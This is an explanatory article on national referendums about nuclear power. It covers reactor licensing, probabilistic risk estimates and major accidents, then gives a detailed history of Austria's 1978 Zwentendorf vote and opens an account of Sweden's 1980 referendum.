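# National Referendums on Nuclear Power as Popular Judgments of Reactor Risk

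## How reactor risk is assessed and how it can be put to a vote

National referendums on nuclear power ask a country's whole electorate whether to build, start, keep or close nuclear reactors. Austria held the first in November 1978, when voters refused to let a finished plant start up. Sweden, Italy and Taiwan have since held their own, and Switzerland has held many. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020) follows five countries that turned away from nuclear power, including Denmark and Germany, where parliament decided without a referendum. The question remains open in Italy and Switzerland. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011, but a law passed in September 2026 reopens the way to it. The Swiss vote on 28 February 2027 on whether to lift their ban on new plants.

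Each country has a safety regulator, the public authority that reviews a reactor's design and operation and decides, or advises on, its licence. The regulator answers a narrower question than the one put to voters.

### How a reactor gets its licence

A reactor needs permission at several stages. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the usual order: site, design, construction, commissioning, operation and dismantling. At the site stage, the regulator considers earthquakes, floods, neighbouring industry and the roads people could use to leave, and it can reject the site. Later it can impose hold points, where work stops until the regulator consents. Typical hold points are fuel loading and first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself.

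Most nuclear plants in the United States were licensed under a two-step process, described in the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the national safety regulator. A company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence from the NRC. For the permit, it submits a preliminary safety analysis report covering the site, the design and the plant's response to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff check this against the regulations and write up their evaluation, and an independent committee of experts reviews it. A board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members then holds a public hearing, which the law requires.

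During construction, the company completes the design and applies for the operating licence, which the NRC issues only if the plant meets all safety and environmental requirements. The NRC holds a hearing at this stage only if someone with an interest asks for one. A company can therefore spend years and a great deal of money on a plant before it learns whether the plant may run. Austria's 1978 referendum came at this stage, between a plant's construction and its operation.

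The regulator's safety finding states whether the reactor meets the legal safety requirements. The wording varies: the NRC looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, while the IAEA advises regulators to authorise a plant only when they have confirmed that it poses no "undue risk". The version of German law at issue in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a Federal Constitutional Court ruling on a fast breeder reactor, required "every necessary precaution" in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology.

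All these formulas set a risk threshold above zero. The NRC has explicitly conceded that nuclear plants cannot operate risk-free. The risk that remains when a reactor meets every requirement is called residual risk. It includes accidents that engineers considered but judged too unlikely to warrant further protection, and accidents that nobody thought of. A positive safety finding does not settle whether the country needs the electricity or whether its people should bear the residual risk.

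### Putting a number on a core melt

The accident that matters most is a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if every cooling system fails, the fuel melts and can release its radioactivity. In 1957 a US government laboratory estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Officials had little more than a poll of experts to tell them how likely such an accident was, and the experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

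In 1972 the commission set out to replace the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the project for three years. The resulting report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which specialists usually call WASH-1400, was the first full-scale use of probabilistic safety assessment on power reactors.

Probabilistic risk assessment uses observed failures to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. Both would then happen together once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies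 of all the paths that end in melted fuel gives the core-melt frequency.

The failure rate of each safety system comes from a fault tree, which begins with the failed system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused it. The method is weakest when failures are not independent. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. If a flood can also disable both pumps, and does so once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they have much less data on floods that disable two pumps than on failures of individual pumps.

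Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (median). For a voter, the more natural quantity is the chance of at least one core melt over the life of a programme. This is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the yearly chance for one reactor and *N* is the number of reactor-years. For one reactor running for 40 years, the chance is about 0.2 percent. For twelve reactors running for 25 years (300 reactor-years), roughly the programme Swedish voters considered in 1980, it is about 1.5 percent.

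The calculation assumes that every reactor carries the same risk every year and that their accidents are independent. Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying this way for the distant future because it thought later reactors would probably be safer than those it had analysed. The calculation could also understate the risk if the analysts had missed something.

The team thought that the most likely core melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. It analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather and population data, and put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, or about 1 in 10,000 over 300 reactor-years. The worst case it calculated, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion. Its executive summary compared such figures with those for fires, air crashes and dam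 failures, and concluded that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

This summary drew objections. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the commission with his misgivings, and in 1977 it appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978, two months before the Austrian vote. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the team had greatly understated the margins of error. Data were thin, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. The group also found that the executive summary described the report poorly.

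On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of event and fault trees, which the Lewis group had called the best tool available when coupled with adequate data. The NRC later published a history of the affair that makes the same criticism of the summary, whose assurance "belied its underlying uncertainty".

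Regulators now use probabilistic safety analysis routinely, but they claim less for it than before. The NRC combines its results with engineering judgment. ENSI's *Probabilistische Sicherheitsanalyse (PSA)* (2025), a guideline from the Swiss safety regulator, covers how to use it to judge a plant's overall safety and the balance among the contributors to its risk. In a study of five American plants done after Rasmussen's, the NRC included failures less well recognised in his time, such as leaking pump seals. It advised caution with any core-damage figure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

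### Three accidents

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, accidents began to provide evidence about reactor risk. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core of one reactor melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, and later studies found no clear effect on public health.

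On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test blew apart a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no full containment building, and its burning core spread radioactive material over much of Europe for about ten days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across the continent.

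On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems. Three reactor cores then melted. About 150,000 people left their homes. Acute radiation killed nobody, but many elderly and sick people died because of the evacuation.

In his essay *Science and Its Limits*, written between the first two accidents, the physicist Alvin Weinberg considered how far such a record tests the estimate. Three Mile Island came after only about 700 reactor-years of operation with light-water reactors, the common type that Rasmussen had studied. If the risk of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one that early was about 3.4 percent. The accident might have been bad luck, or a sign that the estimate was too low. Weinberg thought that differences between the damaged reactor and the ones Rasmussen had analysed explained most of the gap between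 the estimate and the record.

Rasmussen later allowed that his estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Over the 300 reactor-years of the Swedish example, the probability of at least one core melt is then between 0.15 percent and 14 percent. Weinberg expected this range to narrow as experience accumulated. At Fukushima, a single tsunami later led to three core melts, and the simple formula does not account for such dependence between reactors.

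### Estimate and acceptability

Rasmussen's team gave no opinion on whether the risk it had calculated was worth running, and left that judgment to "a broader segment of society". Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had already argued in 1972 that such calculations are not reliable enough for engineers to simply supply the number and citizens to decide whether they can live with it. In *Science and Trans-Science*, he called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be put to science but science cannot answer them. The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was one of his examples. Measuring a rate as low as 1 in 10 million per year would require, for example, building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

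Weinberg used an example from reactor engineering to distinguish questions that experts can settle from those they cannot. All engineers agree that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor fails at the moment the turbine trips, a catastrophe follows unless the plant has further defences. Qualified people disagree about whether all the rods can ever fail together, and no feasible experiment could settle the question. Whether to go ahead with a technology on such evidence depends on values, so Weinberg assigned that decision to the political process.

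Acceptability here means the judgment whether a known or estimated risk is worth running. Two people can agree on an estimate of 1.5 percent and disagree about whether to accept it. One may compare the expected deaths with those from coal, while the other gives more weight to the worst case, or to the fact that the people near the plant did not choose the risk. Nowotny (1976), in *Social Aspects of the Nuclear Power Controversy*, observed that supporters and opponents started from different assumptions and weighed the same evidence differently. She was working in Vienna, two years before the Austrian vote, on a project about how societies judge new technologies. The physicist Hans Bethe had just published a lucid case that nuclear power was safe and necessary, and Nowotny remarked that it was easy to imagine an article that started from other premises and reached the opposite conclusion.

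A voter may reject a reactor because they disbelieve the risk estimate, or because they believe it and are still unwilling to accept the risk, and the ballot does not record which.

### The forms of direct vote

A referendum's effect depends on its legal form. An advisory referendum, such as Sweden's in 1980, does not bind parliament, although parties often promise beforehand to respect the result. In Austria, parliament can pass a law and submit it to voters before it takes effect. The result is binding, so a majority against the law prevents it from taking effect.

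Italians vote by abrogative referendum, which lets them repeal all or part of an existing law but not write a new one. Half a million voters or five regional councils can demand a referendum. Because the question is whether to repeal a law, "yes" was the anti-nuclear answer in both Italian votes on nuclear power.

Swiss citizens can force a national vote in two ways. A popular initiative needs 100,000 signatures and proposes an amendment to the constitution. An optional referendum needs 50,000 signatures and puts an act that parliament has already passed to a vote. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Federal referenda relating to energy* lists both the 2016 initiative on a nuclear exit and the 2017 vote on an act of parliament. A plebiscite, by contrast, is a vote that a government calls, often to win backing for a course it has already chosen.

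A proposal can win a simple majority and still fail if the vote misses a quorum, which is a minimum turnout or a minimum number of yes votes. In Italy, more than half of the electorate must take part, so supporters of a law facing repeal can do better by staying at home than by voting to keep it. In Taiwan, yes votes must outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. A 2025 proposal won a three-to-one majority there but failed because the yes votes fell short of that quarter.

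In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the 26 cantons, or member states, six of which have half a vote each. This double majority applies to every popular initiative, because initiatives propose constitutional amendments. An act of parliament put to a referendum needs only a majority of voters.

The table gives the main votes in order of date, with turnout to the nearest percent.

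| Date | Question in plain words | Result | Turnout | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 Nov 1978 | Should the law allowing the Zwentendorf plant to start up take effect? | No, 50.5% | 64% | Binding vote on a law |
| Switzerland, 18 Feb 1979 | Should nuclear plants need the consent of voters in the region? | No, 51.2% | 50% | Popular initiative, binding |
| Switzerland, 20 May 1979 | Should stricter licensing rules take effect? | Yes, 68.9% | 38% | Optional referendum, binding |
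| Sweden, 23 Mar 1980 | Which of three plans for limiting or ending nuclear power? | Line 1: 18.9%; Line 2: 39.1%; Line 3: 38.7% | 76% | Advisory |
| Switzerland, 23 Sep 1984 | Ban further plants? | No, 55.0% | 42% | Popular initiative, binding |
| Italy, 8–9 Nov 1987 | Repeal three provisions, on the siting of plants, payments to host communities and the state utility's projects abroad? | Yes to all three, 72–81% | 65% | Abrogative, binding; quorum met |
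| Switzerland, 23 Sep 1990 | Phase out nuclear power? | No, 52.9% | 40% | Popular initiative, binding |
| Switzerland, 23 Sep 1990 | Approve no new plants for ten years? | Yes, 54.5% | 40% | Popular initiative, binding |
| Switzerland, 18 May 2003 | Close the existing plants in stages? | No, 66.3% | 50% | Popular initiative, binding |
| Switzerland, 18 May 2003 | Extend the halt on new plants? | No, 58.4% | 50% | Popular initiative, binding |
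| Italy, 12–13 June 2011 | Repeal the provisions that allowed a return to nuclear power? | Yes, 94% | 55% | Abrogative, binding; quorum met |
| Bulgaria, 27 Jan 2013 | Develop nuclear power by building a new plant? | Yes, about 61% | 20% | Turnout too low to bind |
| Switzerland, 27 Nov 2016 | Ban new plants and close existing ones after at most 45 years? | No, 54.2% | 45% | Popular initiative, binding |
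| Switzerland, 21 May 2017 | Accept an energy act that bans new plants? | Yes, 58.2% | 43% | Optional referendum, binding |
| Taiwan, 24 Nov 2018 | Repeal the legal deadline of 2025 for closing all plants? | Yes, 59.5% | 55% | Binding; quorum met |
| Taiwan, 18 Dec 2021 | Bring the unfinished fourth plant into operation? | No, 52.8% | 41% | Binding if passed |
| Kazakhstan, 6 Oct 2024 | Build a nuclear plant? | Yes, 71% | 64% | Called by the president, binding |
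| Taiwan, 23 Aug 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant if the regulator finds it safe? | Yes, 74% | 30% | Failed: too few yes votes for the quorum |
| Switzerland, 28 Feb 2027 | Lift the ban on new plants? | Vote pending | – | Binding |

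## Austria 1978: a finished reactor refused by 50.5 percent

The Zwentendorf nuclear plant stands on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. By 1978 the plant was finished and the fuel for its 700-megawatt boiling water reactor was on site. On 5 November that year, Austrians voted on a law to let the plant start up. They rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and the reactor has never run.

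Both of Austria's large parties had wanted the plant. A conservative People's Party government began the project with the electricity companies in 1967, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Socialist government decided in March 1971 to build it. The federal utility, Verbund, held half of the company that owned the plant, and seven state utilities held the rest. *The Failure of Nuclear Energy in Austria* (Forstner 2020), a chapter in Kirchhof's volume, reports that the government thought a Swedish firm had made the best offer. It still chose a consortium of Siemens, Elin and Kraftwerk Union because it wanted Austrian industry to show that it could build reactors.

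*Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* (Bayer, 2014) reports that in the early 1970s more than half of the region's inhabitants favoured the plant and over 30 percent were indifferent. The Radiation Protection Act gave local people no standing in the licensing procedure, so when the activist Walther Soyka came to the construction hearing in 1972 with more than 900 powers of attorney from residents, police removed him. Opposition spread in 1975, when the government was planning a second plant near Linz. A panel discussion there in April drew more than 3,500 people, including Kreisky.

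### The debates of 1976 and 1977

In April 1976 the government arranged public discussions in ten cities, to begin that October. Experts for and against nuclear power would debate and take questions. The government hoped to avoid confrontations like those in West Germany, where demonstrators had occupied the Wyhl plant's building site for nine months. According to Bayer, the organisers assumed that people objected to nuclear power because they knew too little about it, and would object less once experts had explained it. They expected a neutral or undecided audience, but most people who came opposed nuclear power.

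The Vienna-based IAEA kept notes on the evenings. At the one in Salzburg on 9 December 1976, about how to judge reactor risks, the observer recorded a "festival for professional demonstrators", with chanting and ovations for two scientists who opposed the plant. In Vienna on 27 January 1977, about 1,000 people attended, nine in ten of them opponents. They elected their own chairman and read out their demands, and no discussion took place. The observer plainly disliked the protesters, but the organisers also questioned afterwards whether to go on. Some of the other evenings were calmer.

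The campaign hurt the government's cause. It gave scattered local groups a reason to meet and brought them national press coverage, and in May 1976 they formed an umbrella organisation to keep Zwentendorf shut. It also made the disagreement among experts public. Opponents called the speakers for nuclear power lobbyists, and Bayer notes that young women stood up and challenged the authority of established scientists. The dispute grew to include who was entitled to decide about the reactor.

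The debates were also poorly timed. By July 1977 the health ministry, which acted as safety regulator, had issued 49 partial construction permits, the last on 21 September 1976. The debates opened the following month, so people in the audience had good reason to doubt that anything they said could still affect the plant.

### How the question reached the ballot

In May 1976 Kreisky's government adopted an energy plan with three nuclear plants by 1990. That September the Swedish Social Democrats lost an election partly over nuclear power, and two days later Kreisky put the plant near Linz on hold until there was a solution for nuclear waste. He wanted parliament to decide on Zwentendorf and the People's Party to share the decision, even though his own party had a majority and could have acted alone.

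On 13 December 1977 the government sent parliament its nuclear report, the *Bericht Kernenergie*. Its introduction called the public debate legitimate and said people were uneasy because they had no everyday experience of splitting atoms, whereas they knew burning fuel and making steam from their own households. The report came with four volumes of documents and transcripts of the public debates.

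A parliamentary subcommittee spent 14 sittings and about 65 hours on this material and heard numerous experts and 35 representatives of groups opposed to nuclear power, but it failed to agree. The Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Handelsausschusses* (1978), the trade committee's account of the proceedings, records that Socialist members accepted the government's report in full, while the People's Party and the small Freedom Party rejected it. The Freedom Party objected in particular to the statement that electricity from nuclear energy could be considered safer than electricity from other sources. The People's Party objected mainly to the questions the report left open.

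The business wing of the People's Party wanted the reactor running, while other members had turned against it. In the summer of 1978 the party's chairman, Josef Taus, settled on a position that Bayer calls "yes, but". The party favoured nuclear power, but safety came first, and the safety questions at Zwentendorf remained open. Bayer interprets this as electoral calculation. The Swedish opposition had just shown that the nuclear issue could bring down a Social Democratic government, and Austria's next election was due in 1979. Taus's own explanation was that the Socialists had rejected his two offers of cooperation in 1977.

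Without the People's Party's support, Kreisky turned to a referendum. He had refused one when anti-nuclear activists, the Socialist youth organisation and the industrialists' federation suggested it. Now it offered him a way to avoid sole responsibility for a project that both parties had started. His stated reason was that a narrow majority in parliament could not settle such a question. Marga Hubinek of the People's Party replied that narrow majorities had been good enough for him on abortion and divorce.

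The two parties also disagreed about what to ask voters. In the debate of 28 June 1978, recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Stenographisches Protokoll, 97. Sitzung des Nationalrates der Republik Österreich* (1978), Taus called it unreasonable to make voters authorise a single power station. His party had drafted a rival bill, also to be put to a referendum, seeking consent to nuclear power in principle. A plant would then need, on top of its ordinary permits, a formal government ruling that it was safe. To issue that ruling, the government would have to confirm that radiation monitoring around the reactor worked, that coordinated alarm plans existed, and that the disposal and storage of the waste were secured.

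Under the rival bill, voters would judge acceptability and ministers would be responsible for the safety finding. Under the Socialist bill, voters decided whether this particular plant should start. Taus accused the government of using them to escape a responsibility that the law placed on ministers alone. The criticism has merit, although it came from a party that stood to gain from the government's trouble. Hubinek doubted that the people could relieve the government of the decision, and Heinz Fischer, the Socialist floor leader, asked why she was voting for the referendum in that case.

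The Socialist majority passed its law and defeated a motion of no confidence in Kreisky. The upper house objected, and the National Council took up the objection on 7 July, according to the Austrian Parliament's record of that sitting (1978). The law then went to the voters before the president could sign it.

### What the safety dispute was about

The health ministry relied on its own officials and about 70 outside experts, most of them university teachers, for the plant's construction permits. It also used the reactor safety institute of the national atomic research company and the Vienna branch of TÜV, a technical inspection body. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit und Umweltschutz's *Beantwortung der Anfrage der Abgeordneten Dr. Scrinzi und Genossen* (1977), the minister's answer to a parliamentary question, lists all 49 permits, seven of which corrected earlier ones. The permits imposed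 more than 1,000 safety conditions in total. The reviewers approved construction piece by piece, on the basis that the plant would protect people adequately against radiation.

The geologist Alexander Tollmann, who led the conservative wing of the campaign against the plant, warned about the danger of earthquakes. In 1590 an earthquake centred some 20 kilometres from the site had damaged Vienna. Doctors in Lower Austria had argued in a 1969 memorandum against the plant that nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, even if one was extremely unlikely. The ministry had approved the earthquake-resistant design on 9 June 1975.

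The two positions are compatible. A designer chooses the strongest earthquake that a plant must withstand, and any stronger one is part of the residual risk. The disagreement is then about how well a few centuries of records can show the strongest earthquake a region may produce. An earthquake is also a classic source of common-cause failure.

A plant can have several cooling pumps, but each reactor has only one pressure vessel, the steel container around the core. If the vessel bursts, emergency cooling may not save the core. Engineers therefore rely on good steel, careful welding and regular inspection to make a burst extremely unlikely. The ministry had approved the Zwentendorf vessel on 15 September 1975. How likely a burst remained was the kind of question Weinberg called trans-scientific.

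The People's Party demanded legal provisions for alarm plans covering more than one region, and a reactor safety act to make clear who was responsible for what. The Socialists answered that the demands concerning Zwentendorf's safety had already been met. In February 1978 the construction minister told the subcommittee that six shift leaders had passed their examinations but that the plant still needed more. He had turned down the first candidate for plant manager, who lacked the required degree.

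Waste was the government's weakest point because it had set the standard itself. Experts wrote in the government's own report that licensing operation was unthinkable until the whole chain of disposal, including final storage, was in place. Kreisky had said much the same since 1976. Fritz König of the People's Party told the subcommittee that the chairman of the plant's supervisory board regarded this demand as practically a rejection of the plant, while the government had concluded in the plant's favor.

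The government had no site for permanent storage of the reactor's waste. Hubinek said this required a suitable rock formation about 700 metres underground. The plant's owner had written to the health ministry in 1972 to ask who was responsible for finding one and, by her account, never received an answer. Talks with Egypt and Iran about taking the waste had produced no agreement.

By January 1978 a senior Socialist was asking only for a "plausible statement" on waste storage. In March the owner signed a contract with the French company COGEMA to reprocess the spent fuel, but the accompanying diplomatic notes allowed France to send the resulting waste back. Kreisky's cabinet approved the notes on 16 May. A week later, at Kreisky's prompting, the trade minister wrote to the owner that the chancellor had serious reservations about the contract.

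The disputes over earthquakes and the pressure vessel concerned small probabilities, and voters had to trust one set of experts or the other. The waste problem was easier to judge because anyone could see that the government had not met the condition it had announced for starting the plant.

The hearings did little to help people choose between experts. Four senior representatives of the plant's owner told the trade committee that its technical safety was "absolutely" assured, a stronger claim than regulators make for any reactor. A scientist handed the subcommittee a list of colleagues who thought Zwentendorf was not yet safe enough and wanted a two-year pause. Hubinek said the list included every biologist with a chair at an Austrian university. Josef Wille, a Socialist trade unionist, objected that these scientists had general doubts about nuclear power and had not studied Zwentendorf.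 Both the assurance and the list were poor evidence about the reactor, because the owner's representatives had billions of schillings at stake and biologists could judge the effects of radiation better than the chance of its release. Hubinek thought supporters and opponents had argued with equal eloquence.

### Whether the plant had its operating licence

Accounts of the referendum differ on how far licensing had progressed. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* (1998), a paper by the Salzburg campaign group PLAGE, states that by June 1978 the plant had "all the authorisations, permits, etc., required to go into operation", but official records contradict this.

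The owner applied for an operating licence on 4 October 1974. In July 1977 the health minister said the ministry's experts had proposed granting it in three parts. The first would cover loading the core and preparing for tests at a thousandth of full power, the second would cover running those tests and preparing for higher power, and the third would cover normal operation. None had been granted by then. On 28 June 1978 parliament passed the Zwentendorf law and also asked the government to set up a special reactor safety commission without delay. The commission was to check, before start-up and during operation, that the plant followed every safety rule.

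The owner later sued for compensation. The Constitutional Court (VfGH) ruling *Erkenntnis G46/82* (1983) quotes the district court's finding that the ministry had not yet granted the start-up licence when parliament banned nuclear power on 15 December 1978. The owner did not claim to have held one. According to another decision in the case, published by the legal database JUSLINE, it argued that it had met every condition and had therefore acquired a right to the licence. PLAGE may have mistaken this argument, or the long list of construction permits, for a licence to operate.

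If the ministry had still not licensed the plant by 15 December, Austrians voted on 5 November before their regulator had reached a final safety finding, since there is no sign that it withdrew a licence in between. Voters who wanted to rely on the official verdict had approvals for parts of the plant, assurances from its owner and a government that favoured starting it.

### The vote

Polls had given the supporters a clear lead. As it shrank, Kreisky tied his own standing to the result. "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," he told reporters, in the House of Austrian History's translation (*1974–1978*). He added that he could not say a defeat would leave him unaffected. Some accounts, including a passage in Forstner's chapter, say he promised to resign, but his words were more guarded. He meant to bring out Socialist voters, but according to the museum, he also gave members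 of the People's Party a new reason to campaign for a no.

On the evening of the vote the interior minister announced 1,606,308 votes against the law and 1,576,839 for it, or 50.47 to 49.53 percent. Turnout was 64.1 percent, against more than 91 percent in the parliamentary elections of 1975 and 1979. Forstner gives the results by state:

| State | No (%) | Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 84.4 | 15.6 |
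| Tyrol | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| Salzburg | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Upper Austria | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| Lower Austria | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| Styria | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| Carinthia | 45.9 | 54.1 |
| Vienna | 44.6 | 55.4 |
| Burgenland | 40.2 | 59.8 |

Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, decided the outcome, since the rest of Austria, taken together, voted yes. The no side led in Vorarlberg by almost 69 percentage points. At that margin, about 43,000 valid votes were enough to produce the entire national lead, and the state, with some 300,000 inhabitants, cast well over 43,000.

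Vorarlberg was also the state farthest from Zwentendorf. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, narrowly approved it. Vorarlberg's voters were also thinking of the reactor that Switzerland planned at Rüthi, just across the border. Between 1972 and 1975, up to 20,000 people marched against it, with the support of the leading regional newspaper. Forstner also points to an older resentment of Vienna. In 1964, a crowd of about 20,000 had stopped the federal government from naming a Lake Constance ship after a Socialist president. Even the state's Socialists called for a no in 1978, against their national party's line, which makes it hard to read the result there as a vote against Kreisky.

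Elsewhere party loyalty probably counted for more. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, although Taus himself publicly favored a no vote. Bayer thinks the lack of a party line decided the result, because many supporters of nuclear power in the party had no instruction to bring them to the polls, and turnout was low in the districts it dominated. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the campaign as indirectly a confrontation between government and opposition. The margin was less than one percentage point, so any one of the regional protest movement, the low turnout and the chancellor's hint could have changed the result.

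### The ban and the attempts to undo it

Kreisky did not resign, and in May 1979 he won his party's best result since the war. By then he had taken nuclear power out of the campaign. On 15 December 1978, less than six weeks after the referendum, parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to supply electricity. The law went further than the referendum, which had concerned a single plant, and decided the question of principle that Taus had wanted to put to voters.

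Any later parliament could have repealed the ban by simple majority. The official gazette printed it as an ordinary federal act, the *Bundesgesetz vom 15. Dezember 1978 über das Verbot der Nutzung der Kernspaltung* (1978). The act's full text, quoted in a later Constitutional Court ruling on JUSLINE, has two sections, and neither mentions a special majority or a referendum. Several histories, including Forstner's, incorrectly state that lifting the ban required a two-thirds majority in parliament and another referendum.

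During the debate on the ban, Wille said that the question could be reopened only by another referendum, and a People's Party speaker agreed. By 1981 the Socialists had added that parliament should call such a referendum only by a qualified majority. In 1980 trade unions led a petition to lift the ban, the *Volksbegehren betreffend die Aufhebung des Atomsperrgesetzes vom 15. Dezember 1978* (1980). Parliament must debate a petition of this kind but need not accept it. The petition's draft was an ordinary federal law two sentences long.

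Public opinion had meanwhile moved in favour of the plant, and Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, sought a second referendum. On 21 March 1985 the National Council voted 91 to 90 for his party's motion, far short of the required two-thirds majority. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, although many of its members wanted nuclear power. An ordinary law could have passed with the same 91 votes. The 1978 result stood because the parties had promised a second referendum but could not agree on how to bring it about.

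The company that owned the reactor began to wind itself up that month, a year before Chernobyl. The accident turned this failure into a national consensus. Within days in May 1986, both main presidential candidates, and then Sinowatz, declared the project finished. In 1999 parliament passed a constitutional act for a nuclear-free Austria. Its text, in the legal database FAOLEX, forbids building fission power plants or starting any that already exist. Parliament can amend a constitutional act only by a two-thirds majority. The ban gained this protection in 1999, although many accounts say it had it from the start.

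The plant had cost about 8.5 billion schillings by the end of 1978. One of its directors estimated that keeping it ready to run cost 32 to 55 million schillings a month. At that rate, keeping it ready until March 1985 would have cost another 2.4 to 4.2 billion. The total cost, including upkeep and liquidation, was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. West German plants of the same type took spare parts from it, and nuclear engineers trained there.

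The reactor's owner had sued for 7.2 billion schillings, arguing that the ban was an expropriation. In 1983 the Constitutional Court (VfGH) upheld the ban because it closed off only one of several ways to produce energy. A later ruling added that the loss fell entirely on the company's public owners and that parliament had no duty to compensate the company. Austrians paid for their decision as taxpayers and electricity customers, and no private investor had a claim against them.

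### The IAEA's review

The IAEA avoided open campaigning before the referendum, though it supplied Austrian utilities with information. On 23 November 1978, 18 days after the vote, it met to examine the result. Twenty-one people attended, and a representative of the Austrian chancellery explained the background. Forstner found the minutes in the agency's archive.

Most of the advice concerned how to talk to the public. Meetings should be limited to 50 people, with short talks and plenty of time for informal conversation. Speakers should answer questions in detail and be able to handle simple questions about energy in general. They should mention the risks at the outset rather than concede halfway through that a few "minor problems" remained. They should also stop comparing nuclear risks with the risks of an hour's skiing or half a bottle of wine.

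This was a fair account of what had gone wrong in the debates of 1976 and 1977. It was less useful against the objections that parliament had heard, because a better speaker could not have supplied a final store for the waste or an operating licence. The agency nevertheless drew up a 15-point programme to win public acceptance, with a budget of $87,155, that included training for secondary school teachers and a short rebuttal of the Austrian arguments for voting no. Four of the participants had come from Switzerland, which would vote on nuclear power in less than three months, and three from Sweden.

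## Sweden 1980: three options and no plain yes

On 23 March 1980, sixteen months after the Austrian vote, Swedes chose among three plans for nuclear power. All three called for ending it eventually, but two would first double the number of operating reactors. No plan won a majority. The referendum was advisory, so parliament had to decide what the result meant, and politicians argued about that for the next thirty years. The historian Arne Kaijser called his chapter on Sweden in Kirchhof's volume "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power".

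### A law that demanded total safety

Around 1970 Sweden's utilities and reactor builders planned 24 reactors. Their most influential critic was Hannes Alfvén, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1970 and sat on the board of the state-controlled Atomic Energy Company. He convinced Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of the Centre Party, an old farmers' party that was seeking urban voters. In 1976 Fälldin campaigned against nuclear power and became prime minister. The other two parties in his coalition, the conservative Moderate Party and the Liberals, supported nuclear power.

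The coalition compromised on the Stipulation Act of 1977, which required the owner of a new reactor to show, before loading fuel, how and where the waste could go into "totally safe" final storage. The owner could present either a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel and a plan for storing the highly radioactive waste left over, or a plan for storing the spent fuel itself.

Austria's government had announced a similar condition for Zwentendorf and then softened it, but in Sweden the condition was law. Unlike the safety standards for reactors, its wording left no room for residual risk. Nobody can demonstrate that a store will hold waste for 100,000 years without any risk, so the act's effect depended on how literally a government took the words "totally safe".

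The power companies pooled their research and proposed sealing the waste in canisters and burying them deep in the bedrock, a method called KBS. In October 1978 Fälldin's coalition broke up over how to interpret the act, and the Liberals formed a minority government. The safety regulator, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, approved the method in 1979.

### From petition to referendum

Opponents of nuclear power had formed an umbrella organisation, the People's Campaign against Atomic Power, in March 1978. The Social Democrats, Conservatives and Liberals all supported nuclear power and together held an overwhelming majority in parliament, so the campaign saw a referendum as its best chance. The three parties replied that the subject was too complicated for a referendum. In early March 1979 the campaign began collecting signatures for a petition.

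A week after the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March, Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, announced that his party now supported a referendum. The Conservatives and Liberals soon followed. An election was due in September, and Kaijser explains that a referendum let these parties separate nuclear power from the rest of their politics and keep the accident out of the campaign. Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum*, the anti-nuclear campaign's own account, also attributes the Social Democrats' change of mind to the election. The Social Democrats still narrowly lost the election, and Fälldin returned as prime minister.

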